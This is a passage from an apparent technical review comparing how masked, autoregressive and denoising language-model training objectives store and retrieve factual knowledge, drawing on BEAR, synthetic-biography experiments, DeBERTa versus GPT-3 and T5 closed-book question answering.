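Wiland and colleagues designed BEAR to correct these faults and to compare masked and autoregressive models directly. They started from the 234 relations of an earlier probe and discarded about two-thirds. For example, they dropped people's places of residence because the right answer depends on when a model's training text was written. They also removed subjects whose names give away the answer, such as the Apple Watch in a question about its maker.

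They then balanced the answers so that, within each relation, every possible answer is correct equally often and a model gains nothing by always choosing the same one. The result has 7,731 items in 60 relations, of which 46 have between 5 and 25 possible answers and the other 14 pair each subject with its own answer. A larger version has 40,916 items in 78 relations. Wiland and colleagues checked 100 of its facts by hand against other sources and confirmed 96 of them.

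For each item, the model ranks a set of complete statements, one for each possible answer, as in the Kampala example earlier. Wiland and colleagues wrote three wordings for each relation and averaged the scores. Random guessing would score 4.7%. They tested 22 models, six masked and sixteen autoregressive, but no encoder-decoders. LAMA's original tests had none either, so neither set of results can show how denoising compares.

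### Models of equal size

Eight of the 22 models fall into two groups of similar size. OPT is a family of autoregressive models that Meta released in 2022.

| Model | Objective | Parameters | BEAR | Larger BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | masked | 355 million | 21.5 | 11.1 |
| BERT-large | masked | 335 million | 19.9 | 10.1 |
| OPT-350m | autoregressive | 350 million | 19.6 | 9.5 |
| GPT-2 medium | autoregressive | 355 million | 19.0 | 9.1 |
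| BERT-base | masked | 109 million | 18.4 | 9.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | masked | 125 million | 16.4 | 8.4 |
| OPT-125m | autoregressive | 125 million | 16.4 | 8.0 |
| GPT-2 | autoregressive | 137 million | 13.5 | 6.4 |

The masked models average 1.4 points more than the autoregressive ones in the larger group and 2.5 points more in the smaller group. The order is almost the same on the larger version of the test. Wiland and colleagues call this a "slight advantage" and say it may indicate that training in both directions captures facts more effectively.

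The lead in parameters can be roughly expressed as how large an autoregressive model would need to be to get the same score. Interpolating linearly between the scores of OPT-125m and OPT-350m, with size on a logarithmic scale, puts BERT-base level with an OPT model of about 240 million parameters, more than twice BERT-base's size. The same method, using OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, puts RoBERTa-large level with an OPT model of about 430 million parameters, only a fifth larger than RoBERTa-large. The advantage on this test therefore ranges from negligible to twofold, depending on the pair.

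BERT's lead over OPT also shrinks with size. BERT-base scores 2.0 points higher than the OPT model of similar size, while BERT-large leads its OPT counterpart by only 0.3 points. BERT-large has three times as many parameters as BERT-base but scores only 1.5 points higher. If masked training made especially good use of parameters, adding more should have helped BERT more. However, both versions trained on the same 3.3 billion words, which may have limited BERT-large more than its size did.

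The wording of the statements also affects the scores. The standard errors across the three wordings are between 0.4 and 0.8 points for these eight models. In an example on the project's website, LM Pub Quiz, GPT-2 scores 15.0% with a single wording, 1.5 points above its average for all three. That difference is as large as the masked models' average lead in the 350-million group. The lead might well be real, since the masked model scores higher in most of the pairs, but it rests on four masked models from two closely related families.

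### Gaps between models with the same objective

The first two rows here compare objectives. The other rows, from the same results, show much larger gaps between models that share an objective.

| Higher-scoring | Lower-scoring | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Masked, about 350 million (average) | Autoregressive, about 350 million (average) | 1.4 |
| Masked, about 125 million (average) | Autoregressive, about 125 million (average) | 2.5 |
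| RoBERTa-large (21.5) | XLM-RoBERTa-large (14.3) | 7.2 |
| GPT-2 medium (19.0) | BioGPT (10.8) | 8.2 |
| GPT-2 XL (26.2) | BioGPT-large (13.6) | 12.6 |
| Llama-2-7b (62.4) | OPT-6.7b (43.8) | 18.6 |

XLM-RoBERTa-large, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, has 561 million parameters, over 50% more than RoBERTa-large, but scores a third lower on BEAR. Wiland and colleagues suspect that training on many languages leaves less room for the benchmark's English-language entities.

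BioGPT provides the cleanest of these comparisons because it has GPT-2's architecture and objective, but its developers trained it only on the titles and abstracts of biomedical papers. Wiland and colleagues included it to check that BEAR measures what a model learned from its training text. The check succeeded, and it also showed that changing only the training text can lower a score by 8 to 13 points.

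Llama 2 and OPT are both autoregressive and almost the same size, and Meta released them about a year apart. They differ in the amount and choice of training text and in design details, so the 18.6-point gap can't be attributed to one cause. Google's Gemma-2b, released in 2024, scored 51.5% and beat the 30-billion-parameter OPT model with a fifteenth of its parameters. Knowledge per parameter can therefore vary far more among autoregressive models than it does between the two objectives in BEAR, and a gap of one or two points could easily come from differences in training text.

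### Wikipedia

One such difference favours BERT. Wikipedia made up about three-quarters of BERT's training text, while OpenAI left it out of GPT-2's. Wiland and colleagues drew BEAR's facts from Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database, and gave preference to entities with Wikipedia pages in several languages. For the smaller version, they also required each page to have had at least 10,000 views between 2016 and 2023. They chose well-known entities so that other kinds of text would mention them too, but they acknowledge that models trained on Wikipedia probably still have an advantage. GPT-2 came last in both size groups.

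BERT's results also depend on Wikipedia-style phrasing. BERT-base chose correctly 63% of the time when the statements read "[city] is the capital of [country]" and 65% with "serves as the capital of", but only 20% with "[country] has its governmental seat in [city]". Llama 2 showed no such drop. Wiland and colleagues suggest that BERT's training data, which was mainly Wikipedia, contained too few styles of writing.

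They also scored models on the relations that BEAR shares with T-REx, using the same ranking method for both. The gaps between models were smaller on BEAR than on T-REx. They think models trained on Wikipedia may have had an unfair advantage on LAMA, because the test and the training text came from the same source. This would explain part of BERT's large lead in 2019.

Ploner, Wiland and colleagues (2025) later tested the effect of Wikipedia text directly in *LM-PUB-QUIZ*. They continued the pretraining of RoBERTa-base and GPT-2 on three kinds of text: scientific abstracts, digitised old books and Wikipedia articles. Each model trained on 170 to 280 million more tokens. The Wikipedia text raised BEAR scores the most. Scientific abstracts improved GPT-2's answers to scientific questions, and the old books helped RoBERTa answer biographical and sports questions.

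Training on Wikipedia can't fully explain the differences in score, since RoBERTa-large scored higher than BERT-large even though Wikipedia made up a much smaller share of RoBERTa's training text. The fairest comparison in the table is probably between RoBERTa and OPT, because Meta reused RoBERTa's sources as part of OPT's corpus. RoBERTa-base and OPT-125m have the same number of parameters and the same score, 16.4%. At the larger size, RoBERTa leads by 1.9 points.

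The lead also varies by relation. Ploner and colleagues report that GPT-2 scored 62% at identifying which continent a place is on, while RoBERTa-base scored 45%. RoBERTa-base predicted South America and Antarctica too often, although each of the six continents was the correct answer equally often.

### The lack of large masked models

The largest masked model in BEAR is the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa-large, with 561 million parameters, and the largest one trained mainly on English has 355 million. The largest autoregressive model has 30 billion. The table reflects what developers had built by 2024. According to *Seq vs Seq* (2025), most of the field had moved to decoder-only models, and so few people were developing new encoders that many users still relied on old ones.

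This leaves the view untested at the sizes where models know most of the facts in BEAR. All the masked models scored below 22%, while the best autoregressive model, Llama-2-13b, scored 66.9%. Extrapolating is also difficult because scores rise unevenly with size. OPT gained only 3 points from 125 to 350 million parameters but 12 points from 350 million to 1.3 billion, just beyond the size of the largest masked models. A masked model with 1.3 billion parameters might keep a two-point lead, extend it or fall behind, and we can't tell which from BEAR.

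### How well BERT's vectors match human categories

For concepts, the best-known evidence is BERT-large's high score in Shani and colleagues' grouping test. They placed each item in the sentence "This is a ___." and recorded its vector at every layer. Each model's main score comes from the layer that best matched the human categories.

Their results on which items are typical of their category show more clearly why the masked objective may not be the cause. They measured how similar a model's vector for each item, such as "robin", is to its vector for the category, such as "bird". They then correlated these similarities with the human ratings from each of the three psychology studies, where a correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement. These correlations are for the input vectors, which the network looks up for each token before any attention.

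| Model | Objective | 1973 ratings | 1975 ratings | 1978 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | masked | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| DeBERTa-large | masked | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| RoBERTa-large | masked | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| GPT-2 medium | autoregressive | −0.03 | 0.06 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3 70B | autoregressive | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| T5-large | denoising | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Word2Vec | not a Transformer | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

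RoBERTa-large has the same training objective as BERT and nearly the same design, but its correlations are about zero. DeBERTa, another relative of BERT, does no better than Llama 3. The "encoder advantage" on typicality therefore comes mostly from BERT and CLIP's text encoder. BERT's vectors also lose most of their agreement with human judgments in deeper layers. At the layer that grouped the items best, BERT-large's correlations were −0.12, 0.15 and 0.03.

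Shani and colleagues tried to rule out training data as the explanation by comparing four families whose data they considered comparable (GPT, Pythia, Cerebras and T5). They found that the encoder models still did better, but none of the four families is BERT-type. T5 is the only one with an encoder, and Google trained it by denoising, so the comparison can't support a claim about masked training.

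Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. The main text gives an average agreement of about 0.45 between human categories and the clusters from models' input vectors. In the appendix, none of the scores for the same measure on the three studies is above 0.3. BERT-large scores 0.20, 0.27 and 0.16, and no decoder-only model scores above about 0.16. One column there contains negative values for a measure that can't be negative, so it may be mislabeled. Encoders still score higher than decoder-only models in the appendix, but the size of their lead is uncertain.

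The grouping test may not require much knowledge. Shani and colleagues tracked an autoregressive model, OLMo-7B, as it trained on 2.5 trillion tokens. Its agreement with human categories reached 80% of its final level in roughly the first fifth of training. The number of parameters made no systematic difference in English, but when they translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, larger models did better. They attribute this advantage to the smaller amount of non-English text in training. This suggests that the English version is too easy to separate a model that knows a great deal from one that knows little.

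Other work on word vectors is more favorable to decoder-only models. Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, found that these models cluster related words more tightly than older methods such as Word2Vec and GloVe.

### Word meaning

Another conceptual test is whether a model can tell what a word means in a particular sentence, for example that "bank" means different things in "the bank approved the loan" and "the bank of the river". In *Are Decoder-Only Language Models Better than Encoder-Only Language Models in Understanding Word Meaning?*, Qorib, Moon and Ng (2024) found that decoder-only models did worse on this test than an encoder with far fewer parameters.

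This is weaker support for the per-parameter view than it seems, because the encoder was DeBERTa-V3, which is not a plain masked model. Its developers trained it with ELECTRA's objective, which *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) lists as an alternative to masking. Its success is therefore better evidence for encoders in general, or for an objective that trains on every token, than for masked training.

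A difference in attention could also explain the result without any difference in knowledge. In "the bank of the river", a decoder-only model computes its vector for "bank" without access to "river", the word that makes the meaning clear. The model may have learned both senses and still do badly if the tester takes that vector as its answer.

Large decoder-only models can do well at choosing a word's sense when they answer in words. *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* (2025) found that leading models trained to follow instructions, such as GPT-4o, performed about as well as systems built specially for the task. These models are vastly larger than DeBERTa, so the result does not count against an encoder's advantage at equal size, but it does show that left-to-right training can teach word senses.

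*What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?* (November 2026) suggests that the encoder's advantage may be greatest before much pretraining. When both models started from random weights, the encoder beat the decoder at judging whether sentences have similar meanings, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and common-sense reasoning. After large-scale pretraining, the decoder was best on all three tasks in every setting. On finding answers in a passage, the pretrained decoder led in English, but the encoder stayed ahead in Japanese. All these scores come from fine-tuned models, and the sentence tasks depend on using context as well as on stored knowledge. Even so, an encoder's ability to use the context on both sides of a word seems to help most when the network has learned little else.

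## The view that autoregressive training leaves more usable knowledge

Defenders of autoregressive training argue that a fact is useful only if the model can give it in answer to an ordinary question, and that masked models often fail to do this. LAMA gives the model a blank to fill and BEAR gives it a list of possible answers, but a user's question usually includes neither.

Proponents' main evidence is Allen-Zhu and Li's 2023 work on how models store knowledge, part of their *Physics of Language Models* series. It distinguishes *storage*, the ability to reproduce a fact as the training text worded it, from *extraction*, the ability to give that fact in answer to a differently worded question.

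### 100,000 invented people

A model that knows Lincoln's birthplace may have learned it from a biography, or may have seen the question and its answer on a quiz page. Removing the question from the training text doesn't rule out the second possibility, because other versions of it may remain, including translations. BERT and GPT are also hard to compare because they were trained on different text.

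Using invented people solves both problems, because the researchers control every sentence and can train any model on the same ones. Allen-Zhu and Li made up 100,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes. They drew five of the attributes independently and at random: birth date (from 67,200 options), birth city (200), university (300), major (100) and employer (263). Knowing that someone went to MIT therefore doesn't help a model guess where she was born. The sixth attribute, work city, is always where the employer has its headquarters.

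Each biography has six sentences, one per attribute, and each sentence uses one of about 50 wordings. One biography describes Anya Briar Forger, a Meta employee in Menlo Park with a communications degree from MIT. Her birth city is Princeton, NJ, and her birth date is October 2, 1996.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained a network the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) from scratch on only the biographies. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the same questions about the other half. Only exact matches counted as correct. The model had trained on the second half's biographies but never on questions about them, so it could only get the answers from the biographies.

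*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses an adapted version of the biographies because no fact in it follows from another, so recall can be measured separately from reasoning.

### Storage without extraction

With one biography per person, the model memorised the text almost perfectly. Given the words before an attribute, it predicted the attribute's first token correctly more than 99% of the time. After fine-tuning, it correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the second half of the people. It got 33% of birth dates right and averaged about 5% on the other five attributes. A network with 682 million parameters that trained on each biography 1,350 times also failed.

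The model did far better when the biographies varied more. These are its scores on the second half, in percent:

| Pretraining text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One biography per person, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7 |
| One biography per person, sentences in a random order | 4.4 |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70 |
| Five rewordings, sentences in a fixed order | 41 |
| Five rewordings, each in a random order | 96.6 |

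Translating the biographies into French also raised the score, to about 40%. The only change that lowered it was shuffling a single biography, which gave the model no second version for comparison.

Varied text about some people also helped the model answer questions about others. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" to the training data, with five reworded and shuffled biographies each, and fine-tuned the model on questions about them. Its score on questions about people with only one shuffled biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about those people had not changed. This matters for real models because their training text describes famous people in many ways but may mention a minor town only once. Adding ordinary Wikipedia and book text did not help, so the varied text probably has to resemble the text about the other people.

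Mixing the questions into pretraining from the start also worked. With one biography per person, the model reached 86.6% accuracy on people whose questions it had never trained on.

None of this favours autoregressive training yet. A model trained on next-word prediction can store a fact but be almost unable to retrieve it, and how much of its knowledge becomes usable depends heavily on the training text. *Facts in Stats* (2025) starts from the need for several wordings of each fact and extends this idea with a more abstract version of the setup.

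### Where the model keeps a fact

Allen-Zhu and Li then looked for the facts inside the network. They froze it, apart from a small adjustment to the input vectors, and trained a simple classifier on its internal vectors at six points in each biography, just before each attribute. They measured how early in the text the classifier could name an attribute such as the employer.

With one biography per person, it named the employer about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model had apparently learned that someone with this birth date, this university and this major works for Meta. This works for memorising a passage, but a question gives only the name, so the model lacks the other details it relies on. This also explains the higher score on birth dates, which always came straight after the name.

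With five reworded and shuffled biographies, the classifier could identify all six attributes with nearly 100% accuracy before the first of them appeared. Shuffling sometimes puts the employer first, where the model can predict it only from the name. The model therefore learns to link each attribute directly to the name.

A second test gave the classifier only the person's name. The classifier's accuracy closely tracked the fine-tuned model's score on the questions across all versions of the text. Fine-tuning apparently can't correct the link when pretraining has tied a fact to the wrong words.

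### The same test on a BERT-style model

Since BERT uses the words on both sides of a gap, it might depend less on sentence order. To test this, Allen-Zhu and Li replaced the causal mask in their GPT-2 network with full attention, so that every position could use every other, and kept the tokens and the rest of the design. They pretrained this model, GBERT, by masked language modelling, picking 15% of words and treating them much as BERT did. When a word had several tokens, they hid all of them together.

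The researchers gave GBERT some help because they expected a negative result. It trained for 150,000 steps, against 80,000 for the GPT-2 model. It answered each question by filling in a row of masks, and the number of masks matched the length of the correct answer. The researchers also reported its best result from four fine-tuning settings.

| Attribute | Example | GBERT's answers |
|---|---|---|
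| Birth date | October 2, 1996 | good |
| Major | Communications | good |
| Birth city | Princeton, NJ | poor |
| University | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | poor |
| Employer | Meta Platforms | poor |
| Work city | Menlo Park, CA | poor |

Rewording and shuffling the biographies did not fix GBERT's poor results on the four attributes. Mixing the questions into pretraining gave only slightly better results than fine-tuning on them afterwards. The test with only the name as input showed the same pattern, so the problem was in how GBERT had stored the facts as well as in how it wrote the answers.

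Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that masked training makes a fact hard or impossible to extract unless the fact is a single word, as many college majors are, or several independent words. The parts of a birth date are independent, since knowing that someone was born in October doesn't help to predict the year. But the words in the name of a city, university or company do predict one another, and Allen-Zhu and Li argue that a masked model learns these links instead of the link between the name and the person.

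### Princeton, NJ

For example, suppose the text is "Anya Briar Forger was born in Princeton, NJ", and training picks each word independently with 15% probability.

| Picked for prediction | Share of passes | Best available clue |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 72.25% | no prediction needed |
| "NJ" only | 12.75% | "Princeton", which settles the answer |
| "Princeton" only | 12.75% | "NJ", which leaves only a few cities |
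| Both | 2.25% | the person |

When only "NJ" is missing, the model can predict it without knowing anything about Anya, because Princeton is always in New Jersey in this data. When only "Princeton" is missing, the state narrows the options from 200 cities to, say, four, which lowers the loss of a blind guess from 5.3 to 1.4. Linking Anya to Princeton can therefore reduce the loss by at most 1.4 in these passes, compared with 5.3 when both words are missing.

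At test time, the question contains the person's name but neither half of the city. GBERT had to predict the city under these conditions in only 2.25% of training passes. It trained on each biography about 1,000 times, judging by its number of steps and the length of the text, so it had to predict the whole city about 23 times. The GPT-2 model trained on each biography about 540 times and had to predict "Princeton" without seeing "NJ" every time, after which the state was easy to predict.

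This makes the explanation plausible, but it suggests that masked training should weaken the link to the person rather than remove it. Even with "NJ" visible, the model has to choose among the cities in New Jersey, and the person's name would help. Those who think the choice of hidden words matters most recommend hiding the whole city at once, including "NJ", which would test the explanation directly.

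### How far the GBERT result reaches

GBERT came in only one size, that of the smallest GPT-2, so the experiment doesn't show whether a larger masked model would also fail. For autoregressive models, Allen-Zhu and Li repeated their negative result with a network more than five times as large, and later with a billion parameters and 20 million people. GBERT's longer training also helped less than it seems to. It had 1.9 times as many steps but made predictions on only 15% of the words, so a little over a quarter as many predictions counted towards the loss.

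The length of the answer matters. The GBERT result gives no reason to think that masked training stores single-word answers such as Kampala and Warsaw badly. LAMA accepts only single-token answers, so BERT's good scores there are consistent with GBERT's failure on longer names. BEAR includes longer names, but a masked model only has to rank them. The three studies are consistent if masked models link entities to short answers well and to longer names badly.

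BERT's fixed masking rate may also be part of the problem. A masked diffusion model, whose masking rate $t$ varies, hides both halves of the city in a third of passes ($\int_0^1 t^2\,dt$). But at high rates it usually hides part of the person's name too. The share of passes with both halves of the city hidden and all three words of the name visible is

$$\int_0^1 t^2(1-t)^3\,dt = \tfrac{1}{60} \approx 1.7\%,$$

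compared with 1.4% for BERT ($0.15^2 \times 0.85^3$). The variable rate does reduce the temptation to rely on the state. Among the passes that hide "Princeton" and show the full name, a diffusion model loses "NJ" as well in one third, and BERT in 15%. These figures treat all passes equally and ignore differences in training length, so they are only a rough guide.

It is harder to judge whether the test suits an encoder. GBERT had to fill all the masks at once, and its prediction for each didn't depend on what it put in the others, so an uncertain model could combine Princeton with the wrong state. Filling them in one at a time might have raised its scores. But the test with only a name as input doesn't require GBERT to write anything, and its results agreed with those of the question test. The experiment also provides little evidence about encoder-decoders, since denoising often removes several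 neighbouring words together.

Large masked models now recall facts from an entity's name. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) studied how two masked diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, do so. They hid both the subject and the object of a fact, which left LLaDA unable to give the right answer. They then restored the internal vectors from a run in which the subject was visible, a few layers at a time. Restoring the first nine layers recovered about 94% of the lost probability, and almost all of the effect came from the subject's position. So LLaDA ties facts to the entity, which GBERT failed to do for cities.

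LLaDA, a masked model, recalls facts differently from autoregressive models. Its first attention layer mixes the wording of the relation, such as "was born in", into the vector for the entity, and the next few layers use this mixture to look up the fact. An autoregressive model's vector for a name can't contain information from later words, so the model gathers facts about the entity first and selects the relevant one at the end. Guo and colleagues infer that a masked model's access to a fact depends on how a question words the relation. They found that when they edited a stored fact using one sentence, the change carried over poorly to paraphrases. But similar edits in autoregressive models don't carry over reliably either, and Guo and colleagues did not measure which kind of model answers more questions.

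The biography experiments also test a narrow kind of usable knowledge, because every question starts from the person's name. In a companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li found that autoregressive models could almost never name the person from the attributes.

### DeBERTa and GPT-3

The biographies show what can go wrong in a small model trained on artificial text. For models trained on real text, the most useful comparison is in Samuel's *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024), between DeBERTa, a masked model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. Both models date from 2020.

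Samuel used DeBERTa without further training. To generate text, he placed masks after the prompt, kept the model's prediction for the first one, added another mask and repeated. Without the extra masks, DeBERTa tended to end the sentence too early. For tasks with several possible answers, he ranked the answers with a modified pseudo-log-likelihood. He used the prompts OpenAI wrote for GPT-3, except for translation. The scores below are for prompts with a few worked examples. They are percentages, except for translation, which is scored by overlap with human translations.

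| Task | Format | DeBERTa | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (web searches) | write the answer | 4.4 | 9.7 |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | write the answer | 17.9 | 32.1 |
| Web Questions (web searches) | write the answer | 9.9 | 19.6 |
| Translation, average of six directions | write the answer | 15.0 | 24.9 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | choose | 57.7 | 59.1 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | choose | 39.6 | 36.7 |
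| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | choose | 50.4 | 50.6 |
| StoryCloze (ending a story) | choose | 84.8 | 76.1 |
| SuperGLUE (language understanding), average | choose | 69.6 | 60.0 |

On the three closed-book tests, GPT-3 scored about twice as high as DeBERTa, even though DeBERTa was better at language understanding. Samuel attributes the gap to the masked objective, because a masked model can often find the missing information in the surrounding text during training and doesn't need to store it in its weights. Allen-Zhu and Li give the same explanation on a smaller scale, with "NJ" as the clue instead of the rest of the passage.

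Another possible explanation is the training data. DeBERTa's corpus was 78 gigabytes of Wikipedia, books, stories and selected web pages. GPT-3's included 570 gigabytes of general web text alone, and many of the answers to quiz questions may appear only there. Samuel makes a similar point about translation, where GPT-3 probably saw much more text in other languages. DeBERTa's training used about 3.3 times as much computation as GPT-3's and covered a trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion. But those tokens came from repeating a small corpus dozens of times, which can't teach a model facts that the corpus lacks, and DeBERTa predicted only 15% of them.

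The format of the tests further complicates the comparison. GPT-3 led on every task that required generating text, including translation, while DeBERTa was level or ahead on nearly every task that only required choosing an answer. The science questions also depend on knowledge, and the two models scored almost the same on them. So DeBERTa may store about as much knowledge as GPT-3 but be worse at producing it, either because masked training leaves facts harder to extract or because Samuel used the model to generate text, which its developers never trained it to do. The generation method also affects the results. On German-to-English translation, DeBERTa scored 23.7 with Samuel's method and at most 2.6 with an older one that repeatedly resamples words.

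The reason for the gap may not matter much to a user who needs answers in words, but it matters for the claim that next-word prediction leaves more usable knowledge. Better methods of generating text with masked models would close part of the gap without changing what the models had learned.

### New facts from Wikipedia

The closest thing to a rebuttal is *Bidirectional LMs are Better Knowledge Memorizers?* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). It tests how well models learn new facts and then answer questions about them, the ability that autoregressive training should favour. The facts come from Wikipedia's "Did you know" column, where editors pick about ten a day from new or recently expanded articles. The full collection has 12,290 facts from January 2022 to April 2025 and 77,180 questions.

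Before training on these facts, the models could answer almost no direct questions about them. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 1.9%, and a version of T5 with 220 million parameters scored 0.2%. Zhang and colleagues then continued pretraining each model on the new facts and asked the questions again. The small T5 models beat much larger autoregressive models, whose accuracy on the direct questions was 23% lower. The T5 models kept their lead when the autoregressive models were trained on the same gap-filling task and on each fact as many times. Zhang and colleagues suggest that autoregressive models use less of the context during training.

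One fact in the test is that Kanye West first wrote the chorus of "Gold Digger" from a female point of view. The direct question gives the singer and the point of view and asks for the song. In the original sentence the point of view comes after the title, so a left-to-right model is never trained to use it to predict the title, while T5 is. Wikipedia sentences often have the answer in the middle, so the test favours models that use context from both sides.

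These "bidirectional" models are encoder-decoders that learn by denoising, not masked models like BERT. Google had already fine-tuned this version of T5, Flan-T5, on many tasks, including question answering. The study also starts from trained models, so it measures how they absorb new facts, not what pretraining from scratch leaves in them.

The masking method Zhang and colleagues used may matter most. They listed every possible gap between a minimum and a maximum length and drew the training examples from that list. T5 therefore often had to restore a whole title, such as "Gold Digger", with neither word visible. GBERT rarely had to do this with "Princeton, NJ". The result counts against the idea that only next-word prediction leaves extractable facts, but it is compatible with Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation of why BERT's kind of masking fails.

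## The view that the choice of hidden words matters more than the model family

GBERT stored birth cities poorly when its training left half of each name visible, and T5 learned Wikipedia facts well when its training removed whole titles. Both results fit the view that a model's family matters less than which words it has to predict and how easily it can guess them from the remaining words. If so, hiding names and dates should teach a model more facts than hiding random words, even with the same architecture and training text. Most of the evidence comes from T5 and BART, because denoising lets researchers choose what to remove.

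### Runs of missing words

The T5 paper illustrates its method, span corruption, with the sentence "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week." The training program randomly picks "for", "inviting" and "last" to hide. Because "for" and "inviting" are adjacent, it replaces them with a single placeholder, X, and it replaces "last" with another, Y. The encoder receives "Thank you X me to your party Y week", and the decoder has to write "X for inviting Y last Z", where Z marks the end. The decoder writes one token at a time, so it predicts "for" from the encoder's output, and "inviting" from that output plus "for".

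This version picks each token independently, as BERT does. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* also tried hiding runs of consecutive tokens, for example 25 runs averaging three tokens in a text of 500. That hides 75 tokens, 50 of which are followed by another token in the same run. So when training hides "Princeton", it also hides "NJ" about two-thirds of the time, compared with 15% for BERT. The decoder then has to predict "Princeton" without the state as context, as an autoregressive model does, but it can also use the words after the gap.

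BART's text infilling also hides runs averaging three tokens, so "Princeton" and "NJ" disappear together about as often as in T5. Pretraining for the large BART model hid 30% of tokens, twice T5's share, and also shuffled the sentences.

Both methods still choose at random, so many of the words they hide are like "for inviting" and carry no facts.

### Tests that supply the text

The T5 paper compared denoising with next-word prediction in the same encoder-decoder. For next-word prediction, the encoder received the first part of a passage and the decoder predicted the rest. BERT-style denoising scored 83.0 on GLUE and 69.9 on SuperGLUE, while next-word prediction scored 80.7 and 65.3. The two were about level on translation. The paper concludes that denoising always does better, but in its own results a single causal stack scored 56.5 on SuperGLUE after next-word prediction and 55.0 after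 denoising.

Changing the details of denoising made much less difference. SQuAD scores stayed between 79.8 and 81.0 when the share of hidden tokens varied from 10% to 50%, and between 81.8 and 82.1 when the average run of hidden tokens varied from two to ten. These results are weak evidence against the view that the choice of hidden words matters, because the experiments changed how many words were hidden and in what lengths, not whether they carried facts. The tasks supplied the text that the model had to judge, summarise or translate, so the scores are also weak evidence about recall.

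Lewis and colleagues ran a similar comparison for BART, training models of similar size on the same books and Wikipedia text. A next-word model scored 76.7 on SQuAD, and one trained on text infilling scored 90.8. The next-word model did best on one task, writing long answers to questions using supporting documents. Lewis and colleagues suggest that BART is weaker when the input only loosely determines the output. The long-answer task is probably the closest of their tasks to recall, since the model has to supply more of the content itself.

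*SpanBERT* (2019) tested the choice of hidden words directly in a BERT-style model. Hiding random runs of words generally led to better results on language-understanding tasks than hiding named entities (people, places and organisations) or noun phrases. This is evidence against the view for tasks of that kind, but the comparison did not test recall.

*UL2* (2022), which trains models on a mixture of denoising tasks, supports this view. A decoder-only model trained on this mixture beat a T5 encoder-decoder by 14.6%, while the best of the other decoder-only models was about 10% worse than T5. The decoder-only model did not beat an encoder-decoder trained on the same mixture. The encoder-decoders had about twice as many parameters as the decoder-only models.

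### What T5 can answer from memory

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, measured recall by fine-tuning T5 on question-answer pairs from three closed-book tests, without supplying any passages. They also trained the largest model for 100,000 more steps before fine-tuning, using Wikipedia sentences with a name or date missing. This method, salient span masking, comes from *REALM* (2020), which uses a BERT-based tagger to find names and a search pattern to find dates. It might remove "January 1882" from "President Franklin D. Roosevelt was born in January 1882".

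The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The GPT-3 scores come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), where the model received a prompt but no fine-tuning.

| Model | Parameters | Natural Questions | Web Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 220 million | 25.9 | 27.9 | 29.1 |
| T5-large | 770 million | 28.5 | 30.6 | 35.9 |
| T5-3B | 3 billion | 30.4 | 33.6 | 43.4 |
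| T5-11B | 11 billion | 32.6 | 37.2 | 50.1 |
| T5-11B, further training on names and dates | 11 billion | 34.8 | 40.8 | 60.5 |
| GPT-3, no examples in the prompt | 175 billion | 14.6 | 14.4 | 64.3 |
| GPT-3, several examples | 175 billion | 29.9 | 41.5 | 71.2 |

Larger T5 models did better on every test. The further training raised scores on the first two tests as much as going from 3 to 11 billion parameters did, and it raised them more on TriviaQA. The supervised tasks in T5's pretraining don't explain its scores here, because a version of the largest model trained by span corruption alone reached 52.5% on TriviaQA.

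But in their main results, Roberts and colleagues compare this model only with versions of T5 that had no further training, so those results don't separate the effect of hiding names and dates from the effect of more training on Wikipedia.

The closed-book scores are inexact. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 answers to Natural Questions that the automatic scoring had rejected. Twenty were right but worded differently from the answer key, 20 were right but missing from the key, and 17 were for questions that nobody could answer without more context. Correcting for these raised the model's score to 57.8%.

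Other correct answers may depend little on pretraining. Wang, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?*, report that about a third of the test questions in Natural Questions and TriviaQA closely match a fine-tuning question. They fine-tuned BART on Web Questions and found that 604 of its 609 correct answers also appeared as answers in the fine-tuning data.

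### T5 beside GPT-3

GPT-3 beat the largest T5 by about 11 points on TriviaQA, even after T5's further training, but scored 5 points lower on Natural Questions. This comparison can't show which pretraining objective leaves more knowledge in a model, because GPT-3 has sixteen times as many parameters, a different architecture and different training text. T5 also learned from thousands of question-answer pairs, which show a model what kind of answer each test requires, while GPT-3 saw at most a few dozen examples.

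Size alone could account for GPT-3's lead on TriviaQA. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on its autoregressive model Gopher, reports that accuracy with one example in the prompt rose from 14.2% at 1 billion parameters to 31.1% at 7.1 billion. Training text matters too. On Natural Questions, Gopher scored 20.1% with 280 billion parameters, below the smaller GPT-3's 23.0%. DeepMind suspects that GPT-3's heavier use of Wikipedia explains the difference.

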